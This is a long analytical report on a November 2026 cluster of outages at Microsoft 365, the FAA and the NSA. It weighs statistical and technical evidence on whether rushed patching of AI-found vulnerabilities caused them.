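Doubling the number of outages from 60 to 120 a year makes a cluster of six in a given window 28 times as likely, because all six have to fall in it. At 60 a year, skeptics have to argue that a fairly unlikely coincidence occurred, whereas at 120, such a cluster is more likely than not in any given year.

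Even these figures slightly understate the skeptics' case, because fixed windows miss a cluster that straddles two of them, with three outages at the end of one and three at the start of the next. If the six days can begin on any date, the chance of a cluster over a year rises to roughly 10 percent with 60 outages and 90 percent with 120.

The assumption of independence is harder to defend. One failure can cause another, as when Chase's bug delayed transactions involving other banks and upset their customers too. Companies also tend to change their systems at similar times. Microsoft releases its monthly fixes on the second Tuesday, which in November 2026 was the 10th, two days before the first outage. Both effects make clusters more common than the table implies, even if the yearly total stays the same. But a skeptic can't rely on the shared calendar, because many organizations installing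 security patches in the same few days is close to the AI-patching explanation itself. The Straits Times's version of the Reuters story on patching also reports that Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 vulnerabilities that month, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier.

### Which outages count as comparable

The best available count comes from Ookla, the company that runs Downdetector. Its analyst Luke Kehoe told Walker that users in the United States filed nearly 6 million problem reports in the seven days ending 16 November, the highest weekly total in a year. Microsoft's outage accounted for nearly 3.9 million complaints by Gioino's count, about two-thirds of the total, so the record mostly reflects one very large failure and is not strong evidence that something had changed.

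Ookla, however, counted three major outages in the previous 30 days, compared with a typical five. Five in 30 days is about 60 a year, the lower figure in the illustration.

By that measure the month was quieter than usual, which is the skeptics' strongest statistical evidence. If AI-driven patching had doubled the rate to ten major outages in 30 days, the chance of seeing three or fewer would have been about 1 percent, compared with 27 percent at the normal rate. The 30 days also covered most of the relevant period, since researchers disclosed PHP2Shell on 21 October. However, such a short count can't rule out a smaller increase. If the rate had risen by half, the chance of three or fewer major outages would still have been about 6 percent. Downdetector also depends on complaints from the public, so it could not have registered the failure of a classified network like NSANet.

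The calculation also mistakenly compares six outages chosen loosely with a yearly total of 60 chosen strictly. If only three outages met Ookla's standard for "major" in the month before Walker's article, then at most three of the six did, leaving aside those of 17 November, which probably came too late for the count. At 60 a year, three or more major outages fall in a given six-day window nearly 8 percent of the time, or in four or five windows a year. If Apple's outage counts as a fourth, the chance of at least one window with four or more in a year is about two in three. By a consistent standard, then, the cluster was not very remarkable.

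Anyone who cites a longer list of outages to show how strange the week was should apply the same looser standard to the rest of the year and count every hour-long maintenance failure since January. People tend to forget this once they have noticed a cluster. According to Raw Story, Herrman's list for the week included the National Weather Service, which went dark for nearly an hour because of "routine network maintenance". In a calm month, few people outside the agency would have heard about it. Hanna and Muldowney added Capital One. With the three extra organizations on Hochstein's list and the other banks whose customers reported trouble, coverage of the outages named at least 15 organizations.

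Hochstein's inclusion of Anthropic can matter a great deal, because AI services fail often and their number of bad days has grown quickly. IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* (2026) describes an analysis of 471 days of Downdetector data on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot and the Amazon and Microsoft clouds. High-disruption days on AI platforms, when reports about a service exceeded ten times a baseline, rose from 6 in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026. At that pace, AI platforms alone would have about 200 such days a year. A single long outage can fill several of these days, but adding even half of them to Ookla's 60 would give a yearly total at which clusters of six are common. The analysis attributed the rise to rapid growth, cloud failures and increasingly complex software. Some of what looked like a sudden crisis in November was probably a trend that had been under way for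 a year.

Smaller clusters had happened before. net.wars' *Mean time between failures* looked back on an Amazon outage on 20 October 2025, a Microsoft Azure outage a week later and a Cloudflare outage about a month after Amazon's, all of which affected large parts of the internet. It asked whether these were a trend or a random cluster, as people did again a year later. The Cloudflare outage also took down Downdetector, so the usual record of outages has a gap during a large one. Four failures at Verizon and Microsoft within nine days in January 2026 formed another cluster. Neither cluster was as dense as November's, but both make it easier to believe that large failures can bunch together without a new cause.

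One of two facts that are harder to explain as coincidence is the jump to 67 services flagged on Downdetector on 17 November, from a typical 16. Such a day would practically never happen if services failed independently, but they don't, and complaints are even less independent than failures. CRN notes that during a Microsoft outage in January, users may not have known which product had gone down, and the same confusion can make one broken service look like several. After five days of alarming headlines, people may also have reported slow pages that they would normally have reloaded. These effects could explain much of the jump, but nobody has shown that they explain all of it.

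The other is the size of the outages. The calculation counts a half-hour problem at United the same as the longest nationwide ground stop in 25 years. A failure that comes once in 25 years has less than one chance in a thousand of falling in a given six-day window, and this one came the day after one of the largest email outages on record. Hindsight makes this seem less likely than it was, too, because the country has a great many systems whose worst failure in a generation would make the national news. If there were 200 of them, such a failure would happen about eight times in an average year. The coincidence of the two largest outages is still striking, but the other four add little to it.

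### Ordinary failures with an AI-driven cause

The most common reply to the skeptics was that they had answered the wrong question, because an ordinary failure could still have been caused indirectly by AI. Software has always been prone to breaking after updates, and a botched patch would look the same if AI-found flaws had led somebody to install it in a hurry. Adam Segal wrote in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Real Reason Why Everything Seems to Be Crashing* that organizations were reversing a Silicon Valley motto by moving fast and fixing things, and inadvertently breaking them. Rubio, who had dismissed any connection between the outages, also said that companies' patching sometimes caused "short-term disruption", according to The Straits Times.

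Suppose a man breaks his ankle running for a bus. The X-ray shows a common fracture, which would look the same whether he had overslept or the bus company had moved the departure earlier that morning. A doctor can honestly call the injury ordinary even if the new timetable is to blame. To find out whether it is, somebody would have to ask the man why he was running, or check whether more passengers had fallen since the timetable changed.

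Most of what the skeptics said in November described the immediate cause of an outage, such as a bug, an overload, old equipment or a cascade. Those explanations can disprove the first two links if they show that no change was involved or that the change was not a security patch. They can't disprove the fourth, which is about why people were hurrying. Ookla's count is the exception because it measures how many outages there were, and it showed no sign of an increase.

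The reply shows only that the AI-patching explanation is possible. A failed update from 2015 could also have been rushed. The experts cited by The Straits Times went only a little further, saying that emergency patches had become a major cause of *some* outages and that rushed patches can fail because they change core systems. A skeptic could accept both statements and still deny that an emergency patch caused any of the six outages.

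Old systems and rushed patching could both be to blame. A neglected network may contain a defect for years until a hurried patch exposes it. Hanna and Muldowney's technical debt would then be the root cause, and the AI-found vulnerability would explain why the failure came in November and not two years later. But the two explanations suggest different remedies. If neglect is the main problem, slowing down patches would leave the systems just as fragile and open to attackers for longer, and the money should go to replacing old equipment and paying people who understand it. If haste is the main problem, just a few more days of testing might have prevented the failure.

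Hanna and Muldowney wanted Congress to force a thorough investigation of the FAA's failure, because it can make a public agency answer questions. They doubted that private companies would publish honest accounts of their own failures, but Microsoft published one detailed enough to test at least the first two links.

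## Microsoft 365, 12 and 13 November

Microsoft gave its customers a preliminary report on the outage, dated 15 November, and replaced it five days later with its final *Post Incident Report* (2026). In both, the company blamed a latent defect in the Windows software on its gateway servers. But it changed its explanation of why some of those servers were already out of service that day, which matters a good deal for the AI-patching explanation.

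### From a July update to a worldwide failure

When somebody opens a mailbox in Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for organizations, the request first passes through a gateway server, which Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) compares to a front door. Microsoft 365 has two gateway systems, and Teams can switch between them when something goes wrong. Exchange Online can't, "for scale reasons", so nearly everyone's email stops when its gateways jam.

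In July Microsoft installed an update that it had built only for these gateways. The update contained a defect that could cause lock contention, in which processes on one server have to wait for each other to use the same locked resource. The defect was worse on newer, more powerful servers because their processors have more cores, the units that do the computing, so more processes can compete for the resource at once. Under heavy load, Constantin reports, the contention used up a server's processing power and memory, and the server stopped responding.

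The gateways ran without trouble for more than three months, but by 12 November nearly 14 percent of their capacity was out of service. If 14 of 100 equally busy servers are missing, the other 86 each carry about 16 percent more traffic. Teams had also switched to Exchange Online's gateways about 15 hours before the outage, which added to the load and changed the mix of traffic. A few servers in some regions began to fail at that point. Then North American demand reached its daily peak. Engineers received their first high-priority alert about email at 16:20 UTC (11:20 a.m. in New York).

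As designed, Microsoft's traffic system sent requests from the failed servers to working ones. That works well when a few machines break for unrelated reasons. But the working servers had the same defect, and every transfer pushed them closer to the load that exposed it. In less than two hours, more than 80 percent of the gateways were unresponsive. If 80 of 100 servers fail and demand stays the same, each of the remaining 20 faces five times its normal traffic.

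The failure should have stayed in one region, because Microsoft divides its servers into "capacity units" with gaps between them to contain this kind of cascade. The failure spread across the gaps anyway. In the preliminary report, Microsoft attributed this to "a separate issue", according to Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026).

| Time (UTC) | What happened |
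|---|---|
| July | Microsoft installs the update on its gateways over several weeks |
| 11 Nov | Nearly 14 percent of gateway capacity goes out of service |
| 12 Nov, about 01:20 | Teams traffic moves to Exchange Online's gateways |
| 12 Nov, 16:20 | Engineers receive the alert, and the official outage begins |
| 12 Nov, 19:20 | Engineers have worked out that servers are missing, not that total demand has risen |
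| 12 Nov, 22:00 | Restarts and several other attempted repairs have failed |
| 13 Nov, 07:20 | Engineers begin installing code that reverses the July change |
| 13 Nov, 14:17 | Outlook on the web works normally everywhere |
| 13 Nov, 16:10 | The official outage ends after 23 hours and 50 minutes |
| 14 Nov, 04:15 | Microsoft declares the incident resolved |

Not everyone lost email for the whole period. Redmond (2026), in *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026*, wrote that messages began reaching his organization again at around 10:00 on 13 November, nearly 18 hours after the outage began. Exchange Online was hit hardest, on desktops, phones and the web. Microsoft's final report listed 13 other affected services, including Teams, the Copilot assistant, SharePoint, OneDrive and the security product Defender. Teams chats and meetings kept working for most people, though Windows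 Central's *Microsoft apologizes for outage affecting Outlook, Teams, and Microsoft 365* reported that Britain's National Health Service was among the organizations that could not use email or Teams.

### Why testing missed the defect

Microsoft tested the July update under load, but on older, weaker hardware with fewer cores, where lock contention was less likely, and with traffic that differed from what the gateways later carried. It then released the update gradually. "For more than three months, the change was deployed worldwide without impact," the company wrote in the preliminary report.

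Longer testing on the same machines would probably not have caught the defect. The worldwide release was a far larger trial than any laboratory could run, and the defect did not show up for three months. To catch it, Microsoft would have needed to test a many-core server under the kind of load seen in November. It had the wrong equipment for that, like the supermarket chain that had no old card readers in its laboratory.

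### Why recovery took almost a day

Charles Lamanna, a Microsoft executive vice president, wrote that the company's usual tools for undoing a bad update "were unable to quickly revert the change" because the defect was several months old. Engineers had to write a new update that returned the Windows code to its earlier behavior. Meanwhile, restarting the servers did little good because the backlog of requests overwhelmed each machine as soon as it came back. Engineers eventually restored servers in batches, beginning with Asia Pacific and then Europe.

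The response was also disorganized. *Microsoft Declares "Code Red" After Disastrous Outage* (Landymore, 2026) describes internal memos, first reported by Reuters, in which one vice president compared the situation to a "fog of war". Engineers exchanged more than 11,000 messages across 11 Teams chats, and the diagnostic data they needed was spread across several tracking systems.

These problems explain why the outage lasted so long, but not why it began. Microsoft now wants to resolve worldwide incidents within an hour. If it had done that on 12 November, the same defect might have been a late-morning annoyance in New York and attracted far less suspicion. Any theory about AI and patching only has to explain why the first servers failed, because slow recovery is enough to explain the following 20 hours.

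Microsoft's planned repairs mostly concern how it responds to failures. It declared a "Code Red", its most urgent internal priority. *Microsoft declared a "code red." Here's what that actually means* (Castro, 2026) reports plans to contain failures faster and give engineers a clearer view of them. The company also intends to use more AI agents to help engineers diagnose faults. Landymore is doubtful about this, citing critical incidents involving AI agents at Meta and Amazon, but the choice of remedy is not evidence about what broke the gateways. According to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*, the next steps in the final report run into 2027, and some have no date. Office Watch's *Microsoft Code Red* (2026) points out that customers have no new guarantee in the meantime.

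### What changed between the two reports

The preliminary report listed "three main factors": the July defect, the move of Teams traffic and the missing capacity. *Microsoft 365 outage* (Kelly, 2026) describes a post on X in which Lamanna set out the same factors. The final report distinguished the defect from its three triggers, which were reduced capacity, the Teams traffic and peak North American demand. Microsoft said these conditions, even in combination, were "within normal operating parameters" and would have caused no disruption without the defect. In the terms used earlier, the defect was the root cause.

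After reading the preliminary report, Office Watch told its readers that their email was safe. But Slashdot's *Microsoft Admits Some Emails Bounced During Global Outlook Outage, Reveals New Failures* (2026), which quotes the technology site Neowin, says the final report revealed that some emails never reached their recipients, along with failures that Microsoft had not previously disclosed.

The change relevant to AI is in Microsoft's explanation for the missing capacity. In the preliminary report, Microsoft said nearly 14 percent of the gateways' capacity was out because of "an unrelated issue from the previous day". In the final report, it attributed the loss to "planned maintenance". Both phrases could describe the same event, for example if planned work went wrong and kept servers offline longer than intended. Microsoft may also have corrected an early mistake.

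The preliminary report gave readers little reason to connect the missing servers with patching, since "an unrelated issue" sounds like a breakdown. The final report attributed their absence to planned maintenance, which often includes installing security patches. Patching, which the preliminary report had seemed to rule out, was therefore a possibility again. The final report came out two days after the House hearing, when much of the argument about the outages had already taken place.

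### "Not related to cyber or AI / agents"

On 13 November, while it was still restoring service to some customers, Microsoft wrote on X, "This was a technical issue not related to cyber or AI / agents." Windows Central reproduced the full statement.

The sentence rules out an attack, whether by people or by an AI system. It also rules out the possibility that an AI agent Microsoft was using on its own network shut down or misconfigured the gateways. Those were the two most dramatic fears people had raised, and the detailed account of lock contention that followed makes both hard to defend.

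The denial is less clear about AI-written code, partly because "AI / agents" could mean either "AI or agents" or "AI agents". KIRO 7's *Microsoft attributes massive global email outage to technical issue* (2026) and Castro both took it to mean "AI agents". On that reading, Microsoft denied only that an AI system had been acting on its network, which could be true even if an AI tool had drafted the July update. If the phrase meant "AI or agents", the denial covers the code as well. Engineers had been reversing the faulty change since that morning, so someone at Microsoft could have checked how the code was written, but the company did not say whether anyone had.

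Microsoft's statement "not related to AI" is weak evidence against the AI-patching explanation, even though it would exclude that explanation if taken literally. Microsoft wrote it four days before The Washington Sun published its story about the briefings to Congress. Most people worrying about AI that week were thinking of rogue agents and hackers, and a company apologizing for lost email is unlikely to have considered how somebody discovered whatever flaw it repaired in July. The statement has no bearing on the broadest claim, about the general pace of change.

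Microsoft's statement also said that the fault came from "an earlier network capacity upgrade" and had surfaced after "a recent network change". Neither phrase appears among the causes in the final report's summary. They may be loose descriptions of the July update and the Teams switch, in which case the statement was vague but not wrong.

### The July update and the four links

The first link holds. Microsoft changed its gateways in July, and by its own account the change introduced the defect.

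The second link, that the change was a security patch, is unresolved. Information Age reports that the update was a fix for "a previous issue", and Office Watch calls it a Windows fix. A fix could repair a security hole, a crash or a slow connection. Microsoft's wording doesn't narrow this down, because the company used "issue" for almost everything that went wrong, including the missing capacity and the failed barriers between regions. Castro's phrase "Windows scalability defect" describes the fault that the update introduced, not the problem it was meant to solve.

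There are some reasons to doubt that the July update was a security patch. Microsoft wrote that the defect was "specific to a configuration used by Exchange Online" and absent from standard Windows. If the company had been fixing a vulnerability in ordinary Windows code, it would normally have had to send the fix to its customers too, since their computers would also have been exposed. An update for the gateways alone suggests a problem specific to the gateways, and because they handle huge amounts of traffic, that problem could easily have been speed or capacity. The phrase "network capacity upgrade" in the first statement supports this explanation if it refers to the July update, but it might refer to the installation of the newer, many-core servers on which the defect was worse. Gateways can also have security holes of their own, so this evidence is not conclusive.

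The July update was not an ordinary part of the monthly security fixes that Microsoft publishes for its customers, and it came months before the record batch. The very large batches in October and November show how quickly people and AI tools were finding flaws in Microsoft's products, but they are weaker evidence about what caused this outage.

No public evidence supports the third link. Microsoft has not named any vulnerability that the July update fixed, so nobody outside the company can look up who or what found it. The dates rule out PHP2Shell, which researchers disclosed only in October.

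The fourth link is the weakest. According to the preliminary report, the update "went through safe deployment and saturated globally over several weeks". A company rushing to close a dangerous hole would be unlikely to take that long, unless it considered a faulty update on its main gateways even more dangerous. The testing was inadequate in its choice of hardware. A team in less of a hurry might have obtained newer servers for the test, but Microsoft has not said that haste affected the testing, and a gap in its usual test equipment would explain the mistake just as well.

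The age of the defect is a problem for the most familiar form of the AI-patching explanation. The faulty code was already running worldwide before "Black October" began, and its test took place in the summer, so haste in November could not have shortened it. If Microsoft had been caught up in the rush that Senator Warner described, one would expect a patch in October or early November and a failure soon afterwards.

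Microsoft has published nothing about a secret vulnerability, an AI discovery or a hurried test. An advocate of the explanation would need all three to argue that the rush came in July, when Microsoft too quickly repaired a hole in the gateways that an AI tool had found in late spring or early summer. The dates would fit. AI tools were already finding serious flaws by July, and the government had called bank executives to a meeting about the risk in April. But the slow release counts against this version.

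### Could the November maintenance have been patching?

The most defensible version of the AI explanation concerns the maintenance, not the July update. If AI tools had found so many flaws that Microsoft was installing security patches on its own gateways faster than usual, more gateways would have been restarting at the same time. That would have left less spare capacity when Teams traffic arrived and the American working day began. Even flawless patches could have contributed to the outage by taking servers offline at a bad moment, with the old defect causing the rest of the failure.

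In the summary of its final report, Microsoft did not say what the maintenance was for, so the second and third links are unknown here as well. The maintenance may have been related to Microsoft's monthly security fixes, since the capacity went missing on 11 November, the day after their release. But a company with this many servers is always maintaining some of them, often for reasons unrelated to security.

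Microsoft's description of the maintenance fits poorly with a rush. It called the work "planned", which makes an emergency less likely but doesn't exclude haste, since a company can plan a great deal of work at short notice. Microsoft also said in the preliminary report that the reduced capacity "had no impact on its own", and it described that capacity as "within normal operating parameters", which would be strange if a flood of patches had forced it to take an exceptional number of gateways offline. However, Microsoft has an interest in calling its own decisions normal, and it has not published the share of gateways that it usually has out of service.

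That missing figure matters because patching for AI-found flaws could have contributed to the outage only by taking more gateways offline than usual. Suppose that Microsoft normally has 10 percent of its gateways offline for maintenance and that this patching raised the figure to 14 percent. Each working gateway would then have carried about 5 percent more traffic than usual, which might be enough to start the cascade in a system close to its limit. If the usual figure is also 14 percent, the patching made no difference, even if every offline gateway was restarting to fix a flaw that AI had found.

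Even if the favorable case is right, AI played a modest part. Hurried patching could explain why the gateways failed on Thursday, 12 November, and nearly half a billion people lost their email, but the defect would have been there without it. The other two triggers were a routine transfer of Teams traffic and an ordinary busy morning. Microsoft regards the combination of all three as normal, so it would probably have occurred again before long, and the same people might well have lost their email on another weekday that winter instead.

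## The FAA's nationwide ground stop, 13 November

At about 3:36 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, 13 November, less than five hours after Microsoft's outage officially ended, air traffic control centers began receiving unstable radar and communications data. *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026) reports that the instability spread across 17 of the FAA's 22 en route centers, which direct high-altitude traffic. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy announced a nationwide ground stop, and air traffic resumed at 8:15 p.m.

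Duffy said that radar and communications never failed completely and that more than 3,500 planes were in the air when the stop began, according to Bot Mutiny's *The FAA Grounded Every US Flight Days After Expanding an AI Tool* (2026), a digest of reports by Reuters and others. The previous nationwide stop, in January 2023, lasted about 90 minutes.

The Washington Post's count of more than 18,000 cancellations may be too high. The Straits Times' *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop* (2026) gives the same number for all disrupted flights, which would include delays, and Burke (2026), in *L3Harris Technologies*, counts nearly 10,000 cancellations. The Straits Times also reports that 1.5 million passengers were affected.

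### How one device flooded the network

Much of the FAA's telecommunications network dates from the 1980s and uses time-division multiplexing, which gives each connection its own repeating time slot on a line, even when there is no data to send. Newer networks split data into addressed packets that share the line, and routers forward them. While the FAA moves from one system to the other, it needs devices that translate between them.

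On 13 November, a technician from L3Harris, the contractor that runs the network, was installing one of these translators at a radio communications site in El Dorado, Arkansas. The device was a Juniper model made by Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE). The work was part of a program to replace old copper lines with fiber-optic ones.

FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford told a House subcommittee on 1 December that the main fiber line at El Dorado had a fault the technician did not know about. Because of the fault, the device "couldn't configure itself properly", as ABC News' *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop* (2026) quotes him. The technician "ultimately forced it through", Bedford said in testimony quoted by Focal News' *FAA Chief* (2026), and this set off a "cascading event" on the backup copper line that flooded the network with messages. The flood overwhelmed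 older routers that regulate the flow of radar and communications signals.

According to the FAA, the flood was about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, or 200 to 250 a second. The receiving router has to process each attempt, even if only to refuse it. A device that fails to connect usually tries again, so a failed connection can create more work than a successful one.

Suppose an old router can process 100 requests a second. If 200 to 250 arrive each second, the backlog grows by 100 to 150 a second and reaches 6,000 to 9,000 after one minute. A radar message joining the queue then would arrive 60 to 90 seconds late, and in that time an airliner flying at 500 miles an hour would move 8 to 12 miles. Real routers discard messages when their queues fill up, so controllers would see data come and go, much as they did that afternoon.

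Networks can also amplify a flood. Routers pass some kinds of messages on to all their neighbors. If an overloaded router stops responding, it can appear to have failed, and the other routers then exchange more messages to find a way around it. Bedford's "cascading event" may refer to something like this. It would help explain how one remote site disrupted centers across the country and why controllers had trouble on both their primary and backup lines.

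The FAA at first suspected two sites, El Dorado and a radar site in Amarillo, Texas. Airways Magazine's *Duffy Points to Arkansas Router Error in FAA Ground Stop* reports that the network stabilized after L3Harris blocked traffic from both. That is good evidence that the excess traffic caused the instability, but not of how much each site contributed, because L3Harris blocked both. Later explanations focused on El Dorado.

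### Three weeks of official explanations

By the morning after the ground stop, Schlappig (2026), in *Duffy And Mullin's FAA Ground Stop Press Conference*, was complaining of conflicting stories, and more conflicting stories followed.

| Date | Who | Explanation | How it held up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 Nov | FAA | A "temporary telecommunications outage" | True, but only a symptom |
| 13 Nov | Duffy | Switches and routers "got overloaded with data" | Compatible with everything later |
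| 14 Nov | Duffy | A faulty router during routine maintenance | Revised; the blame moved from the device to its installation |
| 14 Nov | Officials, via Reuters | Possibly a single router that L3Harris had installed | Confirmed in outline |
| 17 Nov | Duffy | Investigators had recreated the El Dorado failure, but its underlying cause was unclear | Overtaken by later findings |
| 30 Nov | L3Harris | Two types of router were incompatible, and a switch from copper to fiber made this worse | Compatible with Bedford's account, except on blame |
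| 1 Dec | Bedford | A "bad installation" on a faulty fiber line, which exposed a design flaw | Preliminary |
| 2 Dec | Duffy | A configuration error and inadequate monitoring | Adds to Bedford's account |

The only real reversal concerned the "faulty router". *What caused the FAA ground stop?* (Boggs, 2026) reported this as Duffy's explanation on 14 November, but he was less certain than that suggests. He also said "We haven't determined what the fault was" and asked whether the user, the installer or the router was to blame. HPE has since insisted that its device "performed exactly as it was configured and did not fail". Bedford's testimony supports this, since he blamed the installation and the configuration.

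Most of the other explanations describe different parts of one failure. L3Harris was replacing copper with fiber, and the new device did not work properly with the older equipment, which could not handle the resulting flood. Bedford said no one had noticed the design flaw until "three different elements combined exactly at the same time".

Bedford called the bad installation the preliminary root cause. In this report's terms, the installation was the trigger, and the design flaw was the latent defect and probably the root cause, because one bad installation in Arkansas should not be able to disrupt 17 control centers. L3Harris had installed the same kind of device at least 68 times without trouble, but even if one installation in a hundred met the conditions that triggered the flaw, the chance of 68 clean ones in a row would be about 50 percent.

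The companies disagree about whose equipment needs repair. L3Harris (2026) said in its 30 November statement that it had asked "the router manufacturer", which it did not name, for a software change. HPE replied that it was not that manufacturer. Its chief executive, Antonio Neri, said the Juniper device was not a router but something closer to "a simple bridge" between old and new circuits. The old routers came from Cisco, so Cisco is the most likely candidate, but Burke reports that Cisco did not respond to questions and L3Harris would not name the manufacturer.

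Each of these accounts suits whoever gave it. "Incompatibility" spreads the blame between L3Harris and its suppliers, "as it was configured" puts it on L3Harris, and Bedford said that L3Harris had failed to notice the design flaw. But they all place the failure in the same equipment at the same stage of the same upgrade. That agreement is stronger evidence than any one of the statements, because each party had an interest in shifting the blame.

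The FAA took precautions before it understood the cause. It disabled a function on the Juniper devices where the trouble began and on more than 60 others. *FAA halting installation of new routers after communications failure* (Richardson, 2026) reported on 17 November that the agency had also stopped installing new ones. As of 2 December, Airways Magazine had found no public announcement that installations had resumed.

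### Old equipment and a $50 billion request

There is strong evidence that the FAA's equipment is old. Bedford said the agency spends a billion dollars a year keeping its 1980s network running, and compared the network to a "1G" telephone system. Duffy said the routers that L3Harris was replacing were about 25 years old and had been due for replacement in 2006. Some of the replacement work is well advanced. Bedford said 3,700 conversions from copper to fiber were complete and 1,500 remained, which matches L3Harris's statement that it had finished more than 70 percent.

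Duffy also had a reason to emphasize the age of the equipment, because he was asking Congress for about $50 billion to modernize air traffic control. He made the request at the Friday night press conference, hours after the network failed. On Sunday he appeared on all five main political talk shows, according to The White House's *ICYMI* (2026). Galindo's *Sean Duffy Says 'I Don't Apologize' for Friday's Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026) reports that in one of those interviews he refused to apologize for the ground stop and blamed decades of underinvestment. President Trump used the incident to press Congress for money the same day.

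The equipment is nonetheless old. L3Harris calls the copper lines "increasingly unsupportable", and Neri, whose company was in dispute with L3Harris, also called the circuits its device connected "legacy". Duffy's claim that age explains the failure is weaker. The old network was working on Friday morning, and it failed when somebody tried to modernize part of it. More money might have finished the modernization years earlier, or it might have paid for more installations like the one at El Dorado.

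Lawmakers at the 1 December hearing raised a different objection, that the $12.5 billion Congress had approved the year before had not been spent, according to Inquisitr's *FAA chief Bryan Bedford says botched router install caused nationwide ground stop* (2026).

The later testimony deserves more trust than the first explanations because it was less flattering to the FAA and its contractor. The first explanations put the blame on old equipment, and so on earlier governments. The later testimony described a bad installation, an unnoticed design flaw and poor monitoring. Duffy told senators on 2 December that L3Harris had not adequately monitored the network during the upgrade and that the FAA needed to improve its own monitoring too, though neither admission helps his request much.

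The FAA's history also gives the skeptics some support. Bedford compared the failure to outages on 9 November 2010 and in January 2023, the latter involving the system that sends safety notices to pilots. Both happened well before AI found large numbers of vulnerabilities in 2026, so the agency has had broadly similar failures without that influx.

### Why people suspected SMART

On 10 November, three days before the ground stop, the FAA expanded SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace Routing Trajectories), an AI planning tool, to all 22 of its en route regions. A new AI system had apparently gone into national use in the same week that air traffic control failed. Tangermann (2026), in *Entire US Airspace Shut Down*, asked on the day of the ground stop whether this was a coincidence.

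The tool was already controversial. *Questions swirl around FAA's new SMART AI system* (Ortutay and Funk, 2026) puts its cost at $875 million. On 13 October, House Democrats had asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, to examine it. They wrote that air traffic staff had apparently received limited training and had little say in the tool's development, and that the AI might "hallucinate safety-critical information", or make it up.

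SMART draws on about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths and the number of controllers on duty. A team near Washington uses the system, which does not direct planes, to work out recommendations about schedules and routes. The team sends these to the FAA's command center, which passes them to controllers around the country to consider.

When a reporter raised SMART on television on 13 November, Homeland Security Secretary Mullin answered, "We're looking at that." According to later accounts from the same day, he said there was no indication of a link. Duffy said there was "no possible way" that SMART had affected the day's events, and that it had no connection to the core systems controllers use to track flights. Air Space Intelligence, which designed SMART, also denied any link.

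Duffy ruled out SMART while admitting that he did not know what had gone wrong. If SMART has no connection to the equipment that failed, he could rule it out without knowing exactly how that equipment failed.

The symptoms also suggest that SMART was not the cause. A planning tool that gives bad advice can send too many planes through a storm or leave a runway idle. Controllers would notice delays and strange instructions, but they would not expect their radar data to become unstable. To make the data unstable, SMART would have had to put a great deal of traffic onto the telecommunications network, and that traffic would have had to stop when L3Harris blocked two sites in Arkansas and Texas.

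The government and Air Space Intelligence both had an interest in protecting an expensive new AI tool, so their denials alone are weak evidence. L3Harris and HPE would each have been better off if that unpopular tool had caused the ground stop, but both argued about routers, bridges and configuration instead.

### What "zero evidence" covers

Mullin said on 13 November that there was "zero evidence" of a cyberattack or a rogue AI system, although investigators had not yet ruled out either one. His statement meant very little that first evening, before anyone had traced the fault, because investigators usually lack evidence for most explanations when they have barely begun.

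Bedford's denial was broader, saying there was "zero evidence of anything AI-related". This plainly covers SMART, and what investigators later found at El Dorado supports his denial.

Taken literally, the denial also covers the AI-patching explanation, since a patch for a flaw that AI had found is "AI-related" in some sense. But like Microsoft's denial, it is much weaker evidence against that explanation, because traffic records, device settings and faulty cables would not show why a manager had scheduled the work. The purpose of the upgrade is better evidence on this point.

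### Security patch or modernization?

The first link holds. L3Harris was changing equipment at El Dorado, and by every later account the change set off the flood.

The second link almost certainly fails, because L3Harris was installing a new device as part of a move from copper to fiber, not repairing a software flaw. The later details describe modernization, though Duffy's early phrase "routine maintenance" could have included patching. Bedford said replacing the Cisco routers with Juniper ones was "ordinary course-of-business stuff".

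Security can be a reason to replace old routers, because manufacturers eventually stop patching their software. But even if a replacement loosely counts as a "patch", there would still need to be evidence that an AI-found vulnerability prompted it. The routers had been due for replacement in 2006, long before AI tools could have found vulnerabilities in them.

The third link has no support either, though one of Bedford's phrases could mislead. He said that the ground stop had revealed "a dormant vulnerability" in the network's design. He meant a weakness that investigators discovered because the network failed, not a vulnerability in the security sense. It can't have been the reason for work that began before the failure. Neither can the software change that L3Harris requested, which is a repair made after the outage.

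As for the fourth link, the words "forced it through" suggest impatience, as does the decision to do the work on a busy Friday afternoon, which air traffic controllers had questioned. But the technician was an Air Force veteran who had done the same job many times, and he may have expected the device to stabilize once running. Even if he was in a hurry, nothing connects this to a flood of AI-found flaws. The replacement was also 20 years late, which fits poorly with the broadest claim, that AI has sped up the general pace of change.

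One version of the AI-patching explanation is still possible. L3Harris said that two types of router were incompatible but did not say for how long. A hurried security patch recently installed on the older routers could have created the incompatibility, and the new device would only have exposed it. The 68 earlier installations would then have gone well because they came before the patch.

There is no evidence that this happened. Bedford described a flaw in the design, not in a recent change, and said El Dorado was different because of the faulty fiber line. L3Harris, which was facing hearings in both houses of Congress about its work, also had a strong reason to mention such a patch, since an emergency security fix at short notice would have been a far better excuse than a bad installation.

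## The NSA's classified network, 17 November

The NSA's outage has the strongest public evidence of the six for the AI-patching explanation. On the day it began, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton blamed it on repairs to PHP, the programming language in which researchers using AI had found serious flaws nearly four weeks earlier. The NSA mentioned only maintenance.

### Three days of disruption

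NSANet, the NSA's internal classified network, was working only intermittently on Tuesday, 17 November, according to a person who spoke to Matishak (*NSA Net, agency's classified internal network, faces unspecified disruptions*, 2026). Tucker and Toropin wrote that the network had gone offline, which may have been true for some employees or at some times that day.

The NSA staggered arrivals at its headquarters in Fort Meade, Maryland, because tens of thousands of people normally log in there at about the same time each morning. Suppose 30,000 people need to log in and a weakened network can process 100 logins a minute. Everyone can get in if they spread their logins evenly over five hours, but if they all try between seven and eight o'clock, 24,000 are still waiting at eight, and their repeated attempts add to the load.

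Staggering was not enough, and by Tuesday evening the agency had closed the campus to most employees. Matishak (2026) reported in *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* that the agency sent non-essential staff a "Code Gray" notice that night telling them to arrive at 10 a.m. on Wednesday, then moved the time to the afternoon. The cafeteria and a Starbucks on the campus stayed closed.

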